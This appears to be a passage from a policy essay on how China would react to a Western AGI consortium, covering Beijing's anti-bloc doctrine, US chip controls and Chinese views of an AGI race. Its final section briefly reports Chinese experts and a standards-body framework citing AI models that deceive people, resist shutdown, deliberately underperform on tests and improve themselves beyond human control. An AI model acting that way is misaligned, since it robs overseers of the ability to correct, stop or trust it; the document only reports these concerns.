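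The next major text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), contains no explicit objection to exclusive groups, though it does call for parties to "reduce and remove technology barriers". Most of its 13 points are about cooperation, including joint laboratories, cross-border open-source communities and mutual recognition of safety assessments. The omission probably doesn't mean that China had softened its position, because on the same day Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, as Cyprus Mail (2025) reported. A simpler explanation is that attacking Washington would have made the plan harder to endorse, since it came out of an international conference in Shanghai and called on all parties to act on it.

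The harshest language is in *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, a white paper that China's State Council Information Office released in June 2026. It accuses unnamed countries of ganging up in "exclusive groups and blocs" and of building "small yards with high walls" or "parallel systems", and it calls on all countries to oppose "bloc politics". These passages are about world order in general. The paper is milder on AI, where it calls for a central UN role, help for developing countries and human control of weapons, and opposes an AI arms race. The complaint about parallel systems was awkwardly timed, because China founded WAICO by a separate agreement a month later, though officials present that organization as support for the UN's work.

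Xi used several of these phrases in his July 2026 speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. He called for true multilateralism and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also opposed "placing one country's security over that of others" in AI, which applies the idea of indivisible security to the technology.

In August 2026, the State Department drafted a letter to warn signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that countries joining China's rival framework would probably be shut out of the American-led coalition, according to ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian replied that China opposes "forcing countries to take sides or creating bloc confrontation on AI", according to the ministry's transcript of the *Regular Press Conference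 on August 19, 2026*. Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026) reports the same statement but translates the last phrase differently.

The 2023 Initiative objected to obstructing a country's AI development, and China had the most obvious grievance. In August 2026 Lin instead defended the right of other countries to choose their partners. This argument has wider appeal, since many governments with no strong view on chip controls would dislike being ordered to pick a side.

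### How much the doctrine binds Beijing

China's public position that closed blocs are wrong may constrain it, because it would lose credibility with the states it has been addressing if it built one. Its conduct so far fits this reading. In June 2026, officials said they welcomed "all parties" to join WAICO, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

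A good deal of evidence also supports the other reading, that the doctrine is a tool for winning over third countries and isolating Washington. An opinion piece in Hong Kong Free Press (2018) complained that people use the "cold warrior" label as a slur against those who challenge the Communist Party's legitimacy. Goldkorn pointed out that while Xi was criticizing other countries' walls, Beijing was strengthening its own Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. In June 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI "should not be owned by major countries" (Global Times, *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026). China is itself a major country with some of the world's leading AI companies, and Mao did not offer to give up any of that position.

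At the ministry's *Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, a reporter from Chinese state television asked Lin about the charge that China was using its AI conference to gain support from developing countries and dominate the competition. Lin didn't answer directly, but said that China opposed ideological lines and "technological blockade" and wanted developing countries to have more access to AI. The next day Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs over five years. He also promised AI cooperation centers with six groups of states, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and a weather warning system for 30 countries. The Chinese government published a plan that day for more international cooperation on data, computing power and open-source AI, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on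 AI* (2026).

The two readings are closer than they look, because opposing exclusive groups is useful to China only if its own groups stay open. Lin could easily answer the American letter because China was not publicly telling any country to choose sides. If WAICO had demanded that its members leave Pax Silica, the reply would have sounded absurd. So even a cynical government has a reason to prefer open membership, at least while it's competing for countries that want to deal with both sides.

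The readings imply different behavior when secrecy would be valuable, for example if China wanted to share advanced chips or model weights with two or three trusted partners. Beijing should hesitate to do this if the doctrine is a real constraint, but if the doctrine is a tool, it would go ahead quietly and call the result a partnership. The public statements aren't enough to show which reading is right, and Beijing could use the qualifier in the 2023 Initiative as an excuse. The tool reading seems somewhat more plausible here, because third countries can't punish an arrangement they don't know about.

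Some people in AI safety take Chinese statements more at face value. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo that the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) updated in October 2026, collects official calls for cooperation against loss of control. It includes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning in January 2025 about "reckless competition among countries". These statements are useful evidence that Chinese leaders talk about the danger, but the memo leaves out the conditions attached to them. For example, it quotes Xi's July appeal to keep AI under human control but stops just before he turns to "overstretching the national security concept", which is part of the same item in the speech. Beijing appears to want safety cooperation and an end to technology restrictions together, and it might respond coolly to a consortium that offered only the first.

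### Partnership without alliance

The doctrine on blocs goes with an older Chinese policy, stated since the early 1980s, of forming partnerships and avoiding alliances. Such a partnership can include trade, technology, military exercises and close political coordination, but not a promise to fight for the other side. The main exception is the 1961 treaty with North Korea, which contains a mutual defense clause. China's 2001 treaty with Russia only commits the two countries to consult if either sees a threat of aggression. Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed to extend it in May 2026. Officials contrast this approach with NATO, which Lin called a "Cold War relic" in Xinhua's *China urges NATO to do serious soul-searching on its role* (2026).

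The State Council Information Office says that China's foreign policy has been steadfast for over 70 years, but its policy on alliances has changed with its circumstances. China signed an alliance with the Soviet Union in 1950, when it was weak and feared the United States. An allied AGI project might be a large enough shock to change the policy again. But China might not need to change it, because a joint AI project isn't a defense pact. China could pool chips and researchers with Russia and still say that it had no alliance.

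China's record in the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO) and BRICS is better evidence than its slogans. The SCO is a security and economic group that China and Russia founded with four Central Asian states in 2001. BRICS is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. China has supported enlarging both groups. The white paper counts 27 countries in the SCO, including partners as well as full members. It also describes China as a driving force behind the expansion of BRICS since 2022 and says China wants more developing countries to join as members, partners or guests. This is China's own account, and it leaves out any doubts other members had.

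Neither group stops its members from working with the United States, whereas a real bloc would limit such ties. India belongs to both groups and to Pax Silica. Kazakhstan, a founding member of the SCO, also belongs to Pax Silica. It signed the WAICO agreement too, according to the ministry's *Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*.

Chinese restraint doesn't explain all of this. India would hardly join an anti-American pact, so a loose group may have been the only kind that could include it. Open membership also brings in rivals. India and Pakistan are both full members of the SCO and fought each other in May 2025, and it's hard to imagine either trusting the organization with the weights of a powerful AI model. The SCO does run centers for security threats, information security and drug trafficking, but cooperating against smugglers requires much less of its members than building AGI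 together would.

Money is another limit. The New Development Bank, which the five original BRICS countries set up in 2015, had approved $42.9 billion in loans for 139 projects by March 2026, far less than Belfield's estimate of the cost of a single leading AI cluster. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes the white paper as a balancing act between global ambition and financial restraint. Training courses and weather warnings suit a government in that position because they reach many countries at a small fraction of the cost of a frontier AI project.

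### The response this makes likelier

China's doctrine and record both suggest that, if the democracies announced a consortium, it would respond with a broad organization that countries could easily join. China would probably expand WAICO or something like it, use the UN's language, and offer models, training and some computing power to any country that wanted them. It would keep its most advanced AI work at home, perhaps with a few discreet bilateral deals. China seems much less likely to copy MacAskill's plan, with a short list of founders and trade penalties for outsiders, because it would lose its best argument against Washington and gain little unless the founders could supply something it lacked.

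None of this would slow China's own AGI effort. Chinese officials say they oppose an AI arms race, but their texts set no limit on how powerful a model a country may train. Beijing could readily cite the claim of equal rights to develop AI as a reason to reject the consortium's training limit. Beijing could also ask India and Brazil to reject the limit, since it would apply to them too.

The prediction that a Chinese-led organization would be open is least secure if the consortium is harsh. If consortium members stopped selling chips and AI-related products to every state that broke the limit, Beijing could present a closed supply network as self-defense, and the other states under embargo would have little reason to accuse it of hypocrisy.

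## Whether Beijing already sees US AI policy as containment

Supporters of an allied consortium could argue that the United States has already provoked China. It has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and Xi Jinping has publicly accused it of containment, which means limiting a rival's power by restricting its technology, trade and alliances. If Beijing already expects the worst from Washington, one more American-led project shouldn't change its plans much. In the simple game described earlier, Beijing would already think American restraint so unlikely that it would race with or without a consortium.

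Chinese leaders seem to think that Washington wants to hold their country back. But they have kept reacting to new American measures, and there is little sign that they have put a full national effort into AGI, so a consortium could still change what they do.

### What Washington has done

Until 2022, the United States aimed to keep its chip technology a couple of generations ahead of China's. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped that goal in a speech that September, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said of advanced logic and memory chips that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also said that export controls had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and that such controls could be used to harm adversaries. A Chinese official reading the speech would have had little reason to expect purely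 defensive measures.

Three weeks later, on October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy or make advanced chips and to maintain supercomputers. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* judged that the rules were meant to dramatically slow, "if not freeze", China's progress. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) interviewed 33 former officials for a history of Biden's China policy and found that the administration considered such restrictions essential to winning a race to AGI. So the controls already served part of the purpose that Aschenbrenner and Amodei later proposed for an alliance. One official told Carnegie that China's angry response to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan that August "enabled us to pull the trigger", which is the kind of behavior the spiral model predicts.

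The Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024. Biden also ordered limits on American investment in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies. In January 2025, during its last week in office, his administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended chip controls to most of the world. Eighteen allies and partners kept nearly free access to American AI chips, most other countries faced caps, and China stayed shut out. A former official told Carnegie that the thinking behind such limits was akin to "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers".

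The diffusion rule is the closest US policy has come to dividing countries into members and outsiders, as a consortium would. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. But on the same day it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, so Beijing had little reason to take the withdrawal as a friendly gesture.

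Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July. Its first line says that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Congress may soon go further. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on December 3 that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a set of chip bills for the annual defense package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three of them. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory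 monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving partner governments 150 days to align their rules.

### Narrow controls and looser ones

American officials have long denied that this amounts to containment. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), Sullivan called the controls "tailored measures" for a narrow slice of technology and rejected Beijing's term "technology blockade". He also noted that US-China trade had set a record the year before.

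He was right that most trade continued. But a control on one product can do great harm if that product is the main input to the most important technology, and the consortium's advocates see AI chips that way. Sullivan's description of the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence" was vague even inside the government. One former senior official told Carnegie that it meant "too many things to too many people".

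Washington has at times loosened its chip export controls, which is the better evidence against containment. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the 2023 rules. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025, relented in July, and in August agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip one generation behind Blackwell. Nvidia would route the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

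Beijing discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip in August 2025, citing security risks, and the next month it told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that officials would let companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance buy a limited number of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why.

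The first H200 deliveries arrived in August, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, but companies had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside mainland China. By November, hundreds of thousands of H200s sat unused in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026).

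Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product line to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On November 17, a day after Washington issued new export rules, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them. Chinese companies that had planned around the H200 lost their legal supply less than a year after Trump approved its sale.

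Neither the spiral model nor the deterrence model predicts that Beijing would ration a chip Washington had agreed to sell. Beijing may have done so because American supporters of chip sales defended them as a way to keep China dependent. Under Biden, Treasury officials argued that American technology inside Chinese systems would give the United States leverage. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own. If Beijing expected to lose access again, it would be sensible to refuse the chips on those terms. Beijing also wanted to protect its own chipmakers, which would have been a reason to limit purchases even if it trusted Washington completely. In either case, selling China somewhat better chips hasn't reassured Beijing much, so this part of the evidence favors the view that its distrust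 is already deep.

### What Chinese leaders say

This distrust predates the chip controls. Wang Jisi, a prominent international relations scholar at Peking University, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that most Chinese observers believed fear and envy were driving the United States to contain China. In his October 2022 report to the Communist Party congress, Xi referred to outside efforts to "blackmail, contain, blockade" China but did not name the country responsible, as the Jamestown Foundation's *After Two Sessions, Xi Turns Focus to U.S. Challenge* noted.

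On March 6, 2023, Xi told political advisers that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China", which had brought the country "unprecedented severe challenges", according to the official report carried by RTHK (2023). He also urged private companies to innovate and become more self-reliant, according to Bangkok Post's *Xi decries US-led ‘suppression’ of China*. Michigan Public's *China accuses U.S. of containment and warns of potential conflict* (2023) covers both Xi's remarks and those of the foreign minister, Qin Gang, who held a press conference the next day.

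Later statements have much the same tone. In July 2026 the Chinese embassy in Washington responded to the three chip bills by telling the United States to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily used the phrase "attempts to contain China" in an article about Pax Silica, *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*. If a loose supply-chain declaration draws the same language as a ban on chip sales, that language can't show how threatened Beijing feels by either.

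Chinese statements have also softened when relations improved. In June 2022 the senior diplomat Yang Jiechi told Sullivan that China firmly opposed defining the relationship by competition. Xi met Biden in Bali that November, five weeks after the chip controls, and China acknowledged in its account of the meeting that "there is always competition in the world". Xi's containment speech came four months later, after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon over its territory. So the general state of relations seems to affect what Beijing says at least as much as chip policy does.

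### What China has done

Chinese spending on domestic chips gives some support to both models. China set up its main national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, eight years before the October 2022 controls, and added a second of about 204 billion in 2019. This early start fits the deterrence model. In May 2024, after the controls, China created a third fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two combined. This growth fits the spiral model, though prices and China's ambitions had also risen by then, so the controls can't explain the whole increase.

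China's mineral controls are more informative because their dates can be compared with those of American decisions. In mid-2023, Beijing began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. On December 3, 2024, it banned their export to the United States, one day after the US Commerce Department announced a new round of chip controls. In April 2025, it began requiring export licenses for seven rare earth elements, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs.

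Beijing took its largest step on October 9, 2025, ten days after Washington extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed companies. It announced that it would control even some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, and would review case by case their use in advanced chips and in AI with military potential. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, each government suspended its new rule for a year.

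These dates suggest that Beijing still responds to each new American measure, and that it will pull back when Washington does. If its hostility had already reached its limit, those measures should have made little difference to what it did. The evidence is imperfect, because the April controls were a response to tariffs. Beijing was also finding out how much leverage it had, and might have used more of it anyway.

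Tarun Chhabra, who helped design the chip controls at the White House and later joined Anthropic, prefers the deterrence explanation. In Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) argued that the Communist Party wants China to be independent of foreign technology and everyone else to depend on China, and that its mineral licenses serve this plan. He said Beijing would accept any arrangement only until it could make all the advanced technology itself. He could be right about the long-term aim, but that aim alone doesn't explain why Beijing acted one day after an American decision and suspended its rules after a meeting.

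### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

The argument that US policy has already provoked China also assumes that China has already made the effort a consortium might provoke. The history of China's chip industry is the best test of that assumption. In 2022, CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* summarized critics' argument that Chinese designers of AI chips couldn't match Nvidia because they had too few customers, and that US export controls would give them Nvidia's. Treasury officials made a similar prediction inside the government. Biden's security staff replied that Xi was trying to replace American technology anyway, and that China lacked the expertise to build the machines that make advanced chips.

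By 2026 the critics could point to some evidence. Science and Technology Daily cites a June Associated Press report that the controls had helped Chinese chipmakers grow faster and had weakened Nvidia's position in China. ASML likewise argues that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of its own chipmaking equipment, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML has an interest here, since China accounts for about 20% of its sales this year.

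Chhabra's testimony of December 2025 has the best figures on the other side. He said the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as China's best domestic ones, and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. He also cited a Politburo study session in April 2025 at which Xi told officials to "face up to the gap" in basic theory and key technologies. Chhabra works at Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies and supports stricter controls, so he isn't a neutral witness either. His figures are also a year old.

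Both sides could be correct, because they are mostly measuring different things. Chinese chipmakers can win most of their home market while their chips remain worse and scarcer than Nvidia's. They also gain customers from Beijing's own restrictions, as when it leaves H200s in Hong Kong, which makes the two sides' claims harder to compare. The controls probably gave China's chip industry more money and buyers than it would otherwise have had, and left Chinese AI developers with less computing power. A consortium that cut off more equipment would probably have both effects again, giving its members a larger lead at first but making their rival less dependent on them each year.

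### What a consortium would add

Even if Beijing is already convinced that Washington is hostile, the threat it faces also depends on how much harm Washington can do. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 90% chance that the United States wants to hold China down. A consortium could raise this to 100% at most, which would increase the harm Beijing expects by about a ninth. But if the consortium doubled the damage a hostile Washington could do, the expected harm would double even if Beijing's opinion of American motives stayed the same.

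A consortium could do this partly by making exclusion permanent. American controls have changed from one president to the next, and sometimes within months, so Chinese leaders can hope to bargain over them or wait for them to change. They would find it harder to wait out a treaty signed by nine founding members, especially if AGI arrived before anyone renegotiated it.

The consortium would also add the pooled capacity of the allies, who now often disagree with Washington. The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act and insists that each country should decide its own export controls, and Dutch members of parliament have backed that position. This resistance is valuable to Beijing. In MacAskill's plan, the Netherlands would co-found the AGI project and share its profits, so it would have much less reason to keep selling chipmaking machines to the project's main rival.

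China could also respond much more strongly than it has. Transformer found no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralize computing power, which a serious state-led AGI project would need. The government's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, doesn't mention AGI at all. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Public plans could leave out a secret program, and the Transformer article sets out to argue that Americans exaggerate the race. But if its account is right, Beijing has believed in American containment for four years, and that belief alone was evidently not enough to make it treat AGI as an emergency or start a crash program.

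Even the wording of American policy may have some effect. At a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant said that the Action Plan's line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, relayed to Transformer by the American researcher Samm Sacks, but it suggests that at least some Chinese debates over AI were still open and that an American document could strengthen one side.

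If democracies announced a consortium, the clearest sign that it had affected Chinese policy would be a decision by Beijing to take chips from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance for a single national AGI project. Four years of controls don't appear to have led Beijing to do that, so a decision within months of the announcement would be hard to attribute to old grievances. A reversal on imports would also be evidence, because a government that expected permanent exclusion should want every good chip it could get, even if that hurt its own chipmakers, and would probably release the H200s in Hong Kong. More money for domestic chips would be much weaker evidence, since that spending was already growing.

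Beijing's reaction to the MATCH Act could give a limited, early indication of how it would respond to a consortium. The act would push allies into a common policy, whereas the ban on Blackwell sales mainly restricts American companies. If Congress passes both in the same defense bill, retaliation against Dutch and Japanese companies as well as American ones would suggest that Beijing fears a united group of allies more than it fears another American ban.

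## Chinese reactions to proposals for a Western AGI project

The clearest official Chinese reply to an American plan for staying ahead in AI came in September 2026 and was only a few sentences long. On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow work on their most advanced models. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he also wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, although he accepted that a worldwide slowdown would need Chinese cooperation.

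Two days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance and that all parties should promote AI that is open to everyone. In the published remarks, he neither said whether China would consider slowing down nor threatened to retaliate. He may have kept the reply mild partly because Trump and Xi planned to meet on September 24 and discuss AI.

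Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported a harsher reply from the commerce ministry, calling the essay "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony. The ministry was probably responding instead to US security agencies, which had accused Chinese companies a few days earlier of distilling American models. ABC News connects the ministry's remarks to that accusation, and a ministry has more reason to answer three government agencies than one company's chief executive.

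Amodei published a second essay on pacing AI in November, and no official Chinese reply to it is known. Guo did criticize American AI policy that month, but he was responding to a new Commerce Department rule that required licenses to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, to keep the chips from reaching China. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Guo called the rule coercion and promised that China would take "necessary measures" to protect its interests. He had answered the September essay with general remarks about governance, so Beijing seems to save its threats for things Washington has done. If so, its reaction to a proposed consortium would probably be milder than its reaction to a real one.

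It's unclear whether Chinese officials ever replied directly to the USCC's 2024 recommendation of a Manhattan Project for AGI, or to the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. If they didn't, that would be weak evidence of how they would react to a Western AGI project, because the USCC can only advise Congress and the Genesis Mission is meant to speed up research by giving American scientists better AI tools, not to build AGI.

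### What state media and commentators objected to

Chinese commentators wrote far more about Amodei's September essay than officials did. A Global Times commentary, republished in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), called the essay a Cold War script for AI. It objected mainly to the order of Amodei's steps, in which the United States would first cut China off to widen its lead and then offer conditional talks about slowing down together. It said this approach was essentially the same as Pax Silica, which it described as excluding China.

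A supply-chain coalition and an essay by one executive have little in common institutionally. If Chinese state media already treat both as parts of one policy, they would surely describe an allied AGI consortium as part of that policy too.

Global Times also interviewed experts for *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a news report that People's Daily Online reprinted. Stan names three of them. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal hostile and groundless, and said Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, noted that Chinese open-source models are among Anthropic's competitors. Liu Shaoshan, who directs work on AI for robots at the Shenzhen Institute, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security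 and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Liu's point is close to the objection in *Against Aschenbrenner* that talk of a struggle for survival helps create one.

Hu Xijin, a commentator and former editor of Global Times, wrote in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026) that he believed Amodei wanted to reduce the danger from AI. But he thought Amodei also wanted the slowdown to be a cage for China's AI industry, and that Amodei was open about this. Hu reasoned that geopolitics is still a much stronger force than AI, so Washington would use any slowdown for its own purposes, whatever its proponents intended.

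None of this is government policy. State media are often more combative than the foreign ministry, and Hu speaks for himself. Their main complaint is still relevant because it would also apply to Belfield's consortium plan, which leaves agreements with adversaries until last. Lizzi Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute in the United States, told the Associated Press that Beijing would obviously ask what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington was restricting China's access to computing power. A consortium would have some answer if it offered inspections or shared safety results from the start but, as Chinese critics have already said, it would have no answer if it offered these only after it had won.

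### Whether China is trying to build AGI first

China's leaders could object to an American AGI project without wanting one of their own. They would probably organize a counter-project only if they believed that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the dominance doctrine. It also describes a replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over much of the work people do without overturning the balance of power between states. Most published Chinese policy fits the replacement doctrine better.

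China's 2017 AI plan set the goals of becoming the world's main center of AI innovation and building an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. American officials often cite the plan as proof of a race, but Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* argues that the 1 trillion yuan target was an ordinary goal for industrial growth and far too small for a country expecting AGI. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 has similar priorities. It aims for more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, which a government could achieve without having the world's best model.

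Americans have sometimes offered thin evidence that China is racing to build AGI. When the USCC published its recommendation in 2024, Jacob Helberg, then a commissioner and now the head of Pax Silica, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Obsolete found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the commission's 793-page report, all in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper by the University of Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues more broadly that the race is largely an American story. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI could one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He mainly questions whether China is racing for that advantage.

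The physicist Steve Hsu met with Chinese investors, officials and researchers in 2024. According to a summary by the writer Gwern, which Obsolete reprinted, Hsu found no Chinese Manhattan Project and little interest in starting one. The people he met thought China could let the Americans take the risks and then catch up within a few years. Nobody wanted to spend a billion dollars on a single training run without clear support from the top.

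But Hsu's account is more than two years old, and Chinese companies have since become much more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Liang met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of DeepSeek's release of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. In February, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective, and Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, slightly more than the government's third chip fund.

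Some official documents also use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean AGI in the American sense or just general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking group, called for attention to it, and the Beijing city government published measures to promote it the following month. The line about "general AI" in the 2026 five-year plan is ambiguous in the same way. Officials could have supported these documents whether they expected superintelligence or only wanted better factory software. This ambiguity is one reason it is hard to settle debates about whether China is racing to AGI, such as the one that ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, held in 2025.

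Most likely, several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, while the government mainly wants AI that is useful, widely used and independent of foreign suppliers. Chinese AI development is consistent with this. In November 2026, Global Times' *美国已经半场开香槟了，但他提醒说：你们看错了中国* (2026) approvingly described a *Fortune* article by the innovation writer Mehran Gul. Gul argued that Americans wrongly expect China to have one or two champions like OpenAI, when it has many competing developers. Even the food delivery company Meituan has its own model, LongCat, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips.

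Gul counts China's large number of AI developers as a strength, since China would stay in the competition if one or two failed. But it also spreads scarce chips across a dozen or more companies. A government that believed the first AGI would decide the balance of power would probably want those chips in one place. It would also be unlikely to leave H200s unused in Hong Kong, and China's decision to do so is perhaps the hardest evidence to reconcile with a state-led race.

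Companies can race without a government plan, though. In September 2026, a post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes low-level code for AI chips, spread widely in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu expected AI to match his work within a year and wasn't happy about it. But if he stopped, he wrote, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also said he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI openly and cheaply. Without an order from Beijing, he reasoned as governments do in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

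If this reading is right, announcing a consortium might affect Beijing less than the consortium's first striking success. A government that plans to catch up later can ignore an announcement, but it would have to react if it concluded that it could no longer catch up. Gwern expects something like this, with the United States demonstrating a working AGI and Xi then realizing his mistake, declaring a national emergency and starting a race of his own. The United States might then be only a year ahead, and Gwern doubts that anyone has a plan for using that year.

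### Calls for a national effort

Chinese experts disagree about AGI, but few prominent ones seem to have publicly urged a crash program in reply to the American proposals. The best-known call for a national effort came earlier, in March 2023. Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist who had returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed giving AGI the same priority as "two bombs, one satellite", the program that produced China's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. He made the proposal as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government but can't make law.

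Zhu has some influence as director of the government-supported Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, but no public program on the scale he wanted followed in the next three years. He doubts that large language models will lead to AGI and prefers systems that learn from little data and understand physical and social situations. If Beijing adopted his approach, it might not need to pool enormous numbers of chips with other countries, and that need is the main practical reason for a counter-bloc.

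This group's size is hard to judge. Officials or military researchers who wanted a crash program would have little reason to say so in public, and censorship limits what others can publish. Liu Shengyu cut short a passage about the future of society in his post because he worried that censors would block it.

### Experts who fear loss of control

The people in China who worry most about losing control of AI have unusually good access to the government. Three of the most prominent are Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science; and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council. All three belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which experts from several institutions set up in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. According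 to MIRI, Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Another member, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said in April 2026 that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe.

Their ideas have reached official documents. In September 2026 China's main standards body for AI and cybersecurity, known as TC260, published a new version of its safety framework. It warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that this could go beyond human control. It also discusses industry reports of models resisting shutdown and deliberately doing badly on tests. ABC News noted that the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for a system to manage AI security risks. He may have had spying and political stability in mind as much as loss of control.

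Singer and colleagues are cautious about how much power CnAISDA has. When they wrote in June 2025, it mostly represented China abroad and showed few signs of testing models at home the way the British and American institutes do. They thought the government supported it mainly to have a part in international discussions, and that economic growth remained the leadership's first priority. The group's warnings have influenced what Chinese leaders say about AI more visibly than what they require of Chinese companies.

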